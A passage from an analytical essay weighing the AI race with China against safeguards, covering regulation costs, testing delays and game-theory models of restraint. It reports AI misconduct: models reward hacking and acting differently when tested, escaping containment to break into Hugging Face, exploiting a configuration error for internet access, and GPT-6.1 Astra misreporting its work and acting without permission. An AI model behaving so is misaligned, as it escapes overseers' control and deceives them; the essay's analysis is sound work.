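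The lead grows only if something stops the rival from getting the same help. A chip shortage might do so, but distillation, open weights and paid access to American models make that help easier to get. METR studied one American company, so its findings can't show which effect is stronger. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations.

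The claim that a small lead will grow into a large one is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't clearly favour haste. Mowshowitz believes the acceleration is real and may soon go much further, but he thinks that if it does so this quickly, it will probably kill everyone.

### What advocates expect from winning

Abiri attributes the boldest claim about victory to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which he says argued that whoever leads in AI first gains compounding advantages that become impossible to overcome. Better AI would improve intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning, all of which would favour the first mover. But the report he cites, by Horowitz and colleagues, is from 2018, and the passages he quotes from it are much weaker. In them, first movers have advantages "particularly for heavy compute algorithms" and intellectual property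 can "lock in future economic success."

A 2025 commentary from the same think tank, by Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri, is closer to the current debate. They say it is critical that breakthroughs happen in the United States, and they want policies to "enable continued AI dominance." Their claim is more modest, because rivals can still overcome a lead that needs continuing policies to sustain it.

Other advocates care most about who sets the rules. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that people must develop AI with democratic values in mind. Abiri calls the wider argument the race-to-safe-first thesis, which holds that democracies should build AGI before authoritarian states can use it to entrench surveillance and repression worldwide.

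Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most developed version of this argument in his June 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. He also thought the lead would make AI safer. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He argued that the country could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

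Aschenbrenner's argument is better than most arguments for racing because it explains what a lead is for. It also conflicts with Zuckerberg's version. If a lead is meant to give a country time for caution, the country has to be willing to use some of that time. A country that is six to nine months ahead can take a month for a test and still be ahead. A country that won't use any of its lead this way doesn't get the safety that Aschenbrenner promises.

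Aschenbrenner could answer that the country should save its months of lead for later, when AI is improving itself and a month of alignment work is worth far more. That may be true, but the government would have to recognise that moment, companies would need people and methods ready, and someone would have to order them to stop while a rival was still catching up. Officials who have spent years saying that every delay helps China would find that order hard to give. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing AI dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

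They also find it strange that Aschenbrenner, who worried so much about permanent tyranny, did not consider that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. They further object that he seemed to assume China would not attack while the United States was building a decisive weapon, and would then either accept American terms or have its government removed with acceptable losses.

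Analysts can only guess whether superintelligence would be a decisive weapon. Some fear that it could cancel out nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome. No experimental results, including METR's on software tasks, bear on this question yet.

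### Abiri's reply over three periods

Abiri tests the promise of security over three periods taken from Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony: roughly the next year, the two years after that, and everything later.

In the near term, Abiri is concerned with cyberattacks and fakes. In May 2023, share prices fell briefly after a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated online. He wants tamper-evident records of where a picture came from, rules requiring platforms to disclose how they promote content, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He argues that countries that drop such rules to go faster immediately make themselves easier to attack.

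This part of his case has the best evidence, because the attacks have already happened, but it is the least relevant to the race. Rules about labelling pictures hardly slow the training of a frontier model, so a country could have them and still race at full speed. The attacks also don't show that a lead is useless, since a country with better models might find the flaws in its own software before an enemy does.

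Among medium-term risks, Abiri discusses biological weapons. He quotes a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that chatbots lower the barrier for non-experts by giving them protocols and helping them troubleshoot. Amodei had predicted that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a biological attack. Whether people have gained that ability is much harder to check than whether an attack has happened. Abiri argues that governments need to test models for this risk before release, because nobody can recall open weights afterwards.

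Abiri's two main arguments are in tension. If capability spreads within months, an American test can delay a dangerous ability only briefly. A Chinese developer might release a comparable model six months later without such a test. Abiri accepts that no country can manage this alone and wants international rules. But a six-month delay could still be valuable if governments used it to improve defences, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Race advocates can't consistently call that delay worthless, since they say a six-month lead would be very valuable.

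Abiri's long-term argument is that if a misaligned AGI controlled important military systems, people might be unable to recall, repair or contain it, so they would have to align it before deployment. This argument depends on forecasts as much as Aschenbrenner's does. Abiri tries to avoid that problem by saying that precaution has few downsides even if AGI never arrives, but this is true only if the precautions cause little delay or the lead they use up is worth little.

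### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to the dangers of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI.

Trading safeguards for speed fails most simply if the country loses the race. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A country that gives up its safeguards and still loses suffers the resulting harms without gaining the lead.

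An AI race could lead to war, since states that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why China and the United States might not: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes on data centres might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly. They add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it would win. They also note that Taiwan, over which the two countries might fight anyway, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

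Arguments like Aschenbrenner's face a difficulty, because the more convincing the claim that the winner will dominate everyone else, the more reason the other side has to prevent that victory by force.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for work on alignment, draws money and people away from it, and makes the two countries less willing to cooperate on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued much the same in *Against Racing to AGI*. There is some direct evidence that the alignment problem is real, since current models sometimes knowingly break rules to get a reward, and they can often tell when they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

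The step from these models to a superintelligence that nobody can stop is a forecast. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but a survey measures expectations and can't confirm them. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either way. They argue that a danger of this size deserves action even if it is improbable.

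They also propose that countries share what they learn about alignment, which a country could do without giving up the race. Each government has a reason to share because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, whereas a model that reliably does what people ask is also more useful. Sharing alignment methods might therefore narrow the leader's advantage.

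## How much safeguards slow AI development

The race argument depends on safeguards causing substantial drag, but the people who make it seldom estimate how much.

### Where the delay could come from

Some of the delay comes from the staff, computing power and paperwork a company needs to follow a rule. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security on the computers it uses for research. The work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a law requiring the same work would presumably have cost about as much.

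A rule can also delay the release of a finished model, which is Zuckerberg's complaint. Legal uncertainty can do the same if a company waits because its lawyers can't tell what a rule means. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, gave legal uncertainty as one of the reasons.

Companies also complain about conflicting state rules, but a company can want fewer sets of rules without wanting weaker ones. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments for "harmonized frameworks" and also asks them to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

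Finally, companies threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might pull out of the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI law, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Within days he said the company had no plans to go. Pulling out of a market wouldn't slow research in San Francisco. Moving researchers from California to Texas would not shrink the American lead, and moving them to London would do little to help China.

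### Rules on models, uses and inputs

Safeguards fall into three groups that affect the lead in different ways. *Frontier rules* govern how companies build and release frontier models, for example by requiring tests or outside review. *Use rules* govern what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants, granting loans, offering chatbots to children or committing fraud. *Input rules* govern the electricity, land and copyrighted text used to make AI.

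Rules on how AI is used have little effect on a country's lead in developing it. A state law requiring employers to explain why their software rejected an applicant doesn't slow the training of OpenAI's next model. Such rules could slow development indirectly if they cut AI companies' revenue so much that the companies spent less on research. But a government could ban a great deal of discrimination and fraud involving AI before that happened.

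The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that rules on the use of AI are the ones race advocates should worry about. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he argues that China expects to trail in chips and models for about ten years and hopes to win by putting slightly weaker models to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons. His example of a harmful rule is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. As he describes it, institutions that use AI to make decisions about people must check every year for discrimination, tell those affected, and let them appeal. He expects this to deter some small organisations from using AI at all.

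Evidence from banking gives some support to the claim that regulation burdens small firms most. Critics of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, said it would do this to small banks. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Dahl, Meyer and Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a survey of community banks to compare compliance costs. These made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, but only 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The survey covered all banking rules, so it can't isolate the effect of Dodd-Frank, but it shows how much heavier fixed costs are for a small firm.

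It is less clear that slower adoption by small firms would lose a race with China. Colorado's law does not cover the weapons and factory robots that Alexander mentions, and requiring employers to hear appeals from rejected applicants does not slow drone development. He also admits that the effects on adoption are hard to measure.

The European Commission tried to estimate the cost of rules on AI use in its 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act. Its consultants listed the tasks each requirement would create and priced the hours they would take. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as one used in hiring, they expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank opposed to heavy regulation, predicted that the act would cost €31 billion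 over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The consultants replied that the think tank's overhead figure applied only to companies that followed none of the required practices already. Both estimates predate the act's rules for general-purpose models, so neither covers delays to frontier AI development.

Input rules can affect the lead more directly, because they can slow the growth of American computing power. A pollution permit that delays a data centre by six months also delays its computing power, unless the company has spare capacity elsewhere. A ban on training with copyrighted books could deprive American developers of text that Chinese developers use anyway, whereas a duty to pay for the books only costs money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and it has continued to release some of the world's most capable models.

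### What testing costs

Alexander roughly estimated the cost of frontier rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which would have the largest developers publish safety policies and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research already did similar tests on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the training cost.

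Alexander then asked people who worked at AI companies. They suggested that safeguards would add 1% to training costs overall, mostly through complexity, personnel and delay. He added another 1% for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2% added in total, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

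His figures also give an estimate in days. He takes a tenfold advantage in computing power to be worth one to two years. If each equal multiplication of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 2% increase in cost is worth

log₁₀(1.02) × (1 to 2 years) ≈ 3 to 6 days

Alexander considers whether he is wrong by a factor of ten. A 10% increase would be worth 15 to 30 days, which is no longer trivial in a race where the lead is six to nine months. He compares this with chip exports, citing a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from a factor of 10–30 to about 2. By the same conversion, a fall from a factor of 10 to 2 is worth 8 to 17 months.

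The calculation has two weak points. The training cost was a guess about a model that did not yet exist, and if the true cost was a tenth as large, the same tests would take up ten times the share of it. More importantly, Alexander counts delay as a monetary cost, but a rich company that can hire more testers still can't recover a month in which it wasn't allowed to train. His 1% includes an allowance for delay, but it comes from a few unnamed employees.

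### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI's experience is better evidence, because its delays actually happened. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, its models escaped from the computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. In early August it also announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra, as Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

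OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 while smaller-scale work continued, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Altman said the pause would affect later releases but that a new model was still coming soon, according to Liu's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and turned to making future models safer. Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it had got worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even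 where that might be unsafe.

Safeguards delayed a frontier model when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests found deception. OpenAI said in November that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows releases but gives it more confidence to proceed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The delay seems to have been short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited a month or two for a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model for research, according to Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*.

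EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Together with the earlier two weeks, that makes about 25 days of interrupted training within roughly three months. If all progress had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have lost about an eighth of a seven-month lead.

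A pause by one American company may barely reduce the country's lead, which depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. While OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A law that made every American company pause at once would reduce the lead more. But each company is worse off pausing alone than pausing with the others. In November OpenAI proposed shared safety standards, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A common rule would remove that disadvantage at home while leaving Chinese companies free to continue.

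Weak safeguards caused some of the lost time. OpenAI had reduced its models' protections to measure their full hacking ability, and it later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. An accident can also lead to further restrictions. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from tests, and asked a court to order safeguards. Alexander had predicted something like this, arguing that modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction later. An estimate of how much safeguards slow development should subtract the delays they prevent.

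This evidence relies heavily on OpenAI's own account. Liu reports that some commenters suspected companies might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. The detailed faults that Jain described make this less likely for GPT-6.1 Astra, but they don't show how long the delay would have been without them.

These delays also shouldn't be blamed on the law, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes some of the company's internal practices as going beyond current legal requirements. A law that requires what a company already does adds little except paperwork, but it stops the company from dropping the practice when a competitor is catching up.

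### A thirty-day test

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and requires a 30-day test before each release. If the leading company stops all other work during the test, it loses 30 days of progress, about one seventh of the lead.

If the company keeps developing its next model while the test runs, and the test takes up a tenth of its research effort, it loses the equivalent of three days of research, or about one seventieth of the lead. The public still gets the model 30 days late, which matters to someone who, like Zuckerberg, measures the race by what people can use.

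The difference grows when companies release models often. With six releases a year, stopping work during each test would set development back 180 days, most of the lead. If work continued during the tests, they would set development back 18 days, and each model would still reach the public only 30 days late, because the release delays don't accumulate. A race advocate therefore has good reason to oppose a rule that repeatedly halts development, but much less reason to oppose one that holds back each finished model for a month.

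Testing a model only after training is less burdensome, but it may not be enough for the most dangerous models because it can't prevent a model from breaking out during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release them. Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

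Continuous safeguards use resources, though they don't have to stop development. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. If that slowed all research by 20%, which is a pessimistic assumption, the company would lose more than two months a year. The true loss should be smaller, because the estimate covers only the computing power used to run models, and companies can make monitoring more efficient.

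### Whether regulation can speed up innovation

Abiri argues that regulation often speeds up innovation, so safeguards may not slow AI development at all. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance. He also says that investment flows towards regulated markets, but this is hard to reconcile with the enormous sums that companies are investing in AI in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law.

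His argument draws on the Porter hypothesis. The economist Michael Porter and his co-author van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to innovate in ways that repay some or all of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more. A company that has to cut its waste may find a cheaper way to make its product. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology.

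This is a good reason to distrust predictions that regulation will ruin an industry, such as Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that excessive rules could "kill" AI, but a weaker reason to expect safeguards to make frontier models arrive sooner. Rules on exhaust fumes encourage cleaner engines, so rules on AI safety should mainly encourage better safety methods. These can improve the product too, since customers don't want a model that misreports its work, but they needn't make it more capable. The benefits can also come too late. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, which took many years to become important. An innovation that repays its cost after five years doesn't help a country protect a seven-month lead. BYD is also a Chinese company, which shows that the benefits of a rule can go to the rival.

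Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Cornelli and colleagues studied the British financial regulator's sandbox in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) and found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. That suggests investors value contact with a regulator. But these were mostly young financial firms, and raising more money doesn't show that they innovated more. Sandboxes also make rules easier to deal with, so the finding is not evidence that stricter rules help.

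People who argue that safeguards slow AI development usually cite Europe, which regulates technology heavily and has few leading AI companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford rejects regulation as the cause. She blames the lack of a truly single digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract enough talent from abroad. Her explanation is plausible, particularly because Europe was behind before it passed most of its digital rules.

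But Europe's rules may still have contributed to its weakness, even if there are other causes. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues found that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and that the number of new ones then fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, and a two-person app developer is a poor guide to a company that spends billions on training. The finding is more relevant to small firms building on frontier models, which would have to comply with rules on how AI is used, than to the handful of companies that determine who leads the race.

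## Whether the rival is racing, and what happens if both sides think this way

China has had binding rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) since 2023. Yet people who make the race argument usually treat a month's delay in the United States as a month gained by China, which assumes that Chinese companies never have to wait for their own government.

### China's rules on AI

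Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who called the first draft of those rules "much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe is imagining." The draft would have required companies to get a licence before launching any generative AI service, and to ensure that its output was true. Abiri reports that the final measures of July 2023 dropped both requirements. Companies still have to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and keep their output in line with "core socialist values."

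Baidu, China's largest search company, unveiled its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. That delay of more than five months is much longer than the one month Zuckerberg worries about. Baidu would probably have spent some of that time improving the product anyway, so the rules don't account for all of it. The rules also cover only services offered to the public, so a Chinese company can train a model and use it internally while it waits for approval.

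China has added rules since then. In September 2025 it began requiring companies to label AI-generated content, though labelling hardly slows the development of frontier models. An amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 also calls for closer monitoring of AI risks.

This doesn't mean that the Chinese government shares the worries of American safety researchers. A model could satisfy the rules on political content and still help somebody make a weapon. Nonzero also suggests that the 2023 draft may have been meant more to keep AI research under central control than to slow it. But the rules do show that Beijing will make companies delay releases to protect something it cares about. Americans who oppose all testing before release because they think China has none are mistaken, since China does require some.

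Abiri thinks Beijing is also making a version of the Regulation Sacrifice, and his main evidence is that it eased the draft. He cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. He also concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. The easing is weak evidence of a race, because no chatbot could have met the accuracy requirement, so the government had a reason to drop it whether or not it was racing.

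### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Xi Jinping talks about AI as a contest. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies." In April 2025 he called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges." Abiri quotes both speeches.

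Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China already racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). But he does not deny that AI could make a country dominant, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent.

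Chinese planning documents support him. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across the economy. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article, which draws on a paper the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote in *Against racing to AGI* that they did not think a race to AGI was under way.

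The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Transformer replies that these companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company with the same ambition may spend less because it can't get chips or capital.

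Public plans are also poor evidence about secret ones, because a government that hoped to win a decisive military advantage would have good reason not to say so. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reassures readers that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Even if that is true, China's military might still use their models. Anthropic is a civilian company, and American commanders used its model to choose targets in Iran.

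China is competing hard in AI, but there is no good public evidence of a state-led sprint to superintelligence. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before a totalitarian rival. It matters much less to Sacks, who sees China as a rival because it is trying to spread its AI through the world's factories and offices, whether or not it wants superintelligence.

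*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that race advocates often say China would race whatever the United States did. Arbel and Tokson think that American talk of a race could help cause one, because each government would take the other's investment as a threat and respond with more of its own, a pattern political scientists call a *security dilemma*. There is a little evidence of this, though it comes from one person. Transformer reports that when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. American talk can't have created China's ambitions, since the State Council's 2017 plan came before most of it, but it could still turn a commercial rivalry into a military one.

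### Two versions of the race

Suppose that both governments reason like race advocates. Whether each is right to drop its safeguards then depends partly on what the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, uses a simple game-theory model to study this situation. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk, which amounts to keeping their safeguards or cutting them.

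Suppose one of the two countries is certain to build AGI first. In this example with invented numbers, coming first is worth 10 points and coming second is worth 2. If both countries keep their safeguards or both cut them, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one cuts them, the other's chance falls to 25%. If at least one cuts them, both lose *c* points, the expected loss from a catastrophe.

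Here are the results when *c* is 1. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China keeps safeguards | China cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps safeguards** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US cuts safeguards** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If China keeps its safeguards, the United States gets 7 by cutting its own and 6 by keeping them. If China cuts, the United States gets 5 by cutting and 3 by keeping. The United States does better by cutting whatever China does, and China is in the same position, so both cut and get 5, when each would have got 6 if both had kept their safeguards.

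Now let *c* be 4 and leave everything else alone.

| | China keeps safeguards | China cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps safeguards** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US cuts safeguards** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. A country is still better off cutting its safeguards if its rival cuts them, but it is now better off keeping them if its rival does. If both countries have safeguards and expect each other to keep them, neither has a reason to cut them.

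The game changes where the advantage gained by cutting equals the cost of catastrophe. With *A* and *B* as the values of coming first and second, and *x* as the careful country's chance of coming first, it is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2 in both tables.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint isn't enough, because a country gains by cheating on a partner that complies. A treaty would need to penalize cutting by more than 1 point to remove that gain. The countries could also agree to share the benefits of AGI. If coming second were worth 7 points, the advantage gained by cutting would fall to 0.75, and the game would become an assurance game even with *c* at 1.

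In the assurance game, each government mainly needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back. With these numbers, keeping safeguards is the better choice if the probability that the rival keeps its own is greater than 2/*c*. This threshold is 50% when *c* is 4 and 20% when *c* is 10, so a government that fears catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival. Loud talk of winning at all costs is harmful here because it makes the other side less confident that the government will keep its safeguards.

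Neither table supports giving up the race alone if China is sure to cut its safeguards. This part of the race argument holds, but it depends on the assumption that the second country to cut adds nothing to the danger. If the harm from a catastrophe doubled when both cut, both countries would get −2 in the bottom right cell of the second table, and keeping safeguards would be better whatever China did. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change their results.

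The model also leaves out present harm. Suppose a country that cuts its safeguards suffers 1.5 points of fraud and other damage at home. In the first table, its payoff from cutting against a careful rival then falls from 7 to 5.5, below the 6 it gets from keeping its safeguards. Counting this harm turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Which game the countries are playing

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In its model, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss if AI escapes control, and *p* the probability of that loss. Building while the other side holds back is a bad bet if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

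p > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the harm and the benefit are equal.

This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to China, because if China has stopped, an America that also stops can't lose to it. The severity of a defeat therefore can't by itself turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make a government demand much stronger proof that China really has stopped.

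Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue from the race advocates' own assumptions. If superintelligence could overpower a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. This is a good reason to think the possible loss is enormous, but it doesn't show how likely the loss is, and Katzke and Futerman don't give a probability.

People disagree most about that probability, and the governments have to agree on it to some extent. Suppose Washington thinks *c* is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 4. Washington cuts its safeguards whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, expecting this, cuts its own. Evidence about how often AI models escape control could therefore help both countries even if neither trusts the other, as long as both believe it.

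The tables also rest on the assumption that each government cares about how well its own country does. A government that cares only about being ahead would subtract the rival's score from its own. In the second table, the United States would then score 4 for cutting alone, −4 for being the only one to hold back, and 0 otherwise. Cutting would always be better, however large the shared catastrophe. This is a poor way to value a country's future, because a disaster that ruins both countries would count as no worse than peace.

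### How much safety a racing team gives up

Developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models this choice. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0, the team doesn't mind at all, and at 1, it minds as much as it would mind a disaster.

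Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore overtakes if *s* is greater than Δ/e, and the most safety the leader can afford is

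s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts that to 40%. So does doubling the lead, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for caution.

The model compares the lead with the delay that safeguards would cause. If full safeguards would delay the leader by seven months, a leader who is seven months ahead can adopt them and just avoid falling behind. If they would take one month, that leader would still be six months ahead. So the model is alarming only if safeguards cause a long delay relative to the lead, and most of the evidence on testing suggests that they don't.

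In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, adding teams can make disaster more likely, and so can giving teams more information about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must give up to win. Without that information, it might give up safety for nothing. Abraham and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race.

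Regulating such a race does not always help. In *To Regulate or Not*, The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) modelled developers who either take precautions or skip them and risk a setback. When supremacy is close, developers who skip precautions tend to win. If the risk is low, the group does better by going fast, and if it is high enough, developers take care without being told to. Regulation helps when the risk is in between, where each developer prefers to skip precautions but all would be better off taking them. When supremacy is far off, Han and colleagues found some conditions in which encouraging more risk would help. But they counted only the developers' own gains and losses, not harm to others such as a defrauded pensioner, so regulation probably helps the public across a wider range of risks than the model shows.

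Timing also matters in a second model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries collect some return each round until AGI arrives. Suppose each country in the prisoner's dilemma above has to stick to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable if the careful pace earns at least 0.11 points more per round than the fast one. At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least one point more. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma should therefore find restraint easier to agree on while AGI still seems distant. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that catastrophic risks that accumulate along the way could create new reasons to cooperate.

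### What mutual restraint would need

In all the games that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country wants to speed up if it believes its rival will. They therefore put great weight on *verification*, ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they mention as a case of adversaries restraining themselves, is a better example of what goes wrong without verification. The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

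Some of the facts that would need checking under an AI treaty are easy to observe. Epoch AI made its rough estimate of Horinger's size from satellite photographs, without China's help. But photographs can't show which model the chips there are training or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. Checking that would require inspectors, trustworthy monitoring equipment or access to company records, any of which could expose commercial and military secrets.

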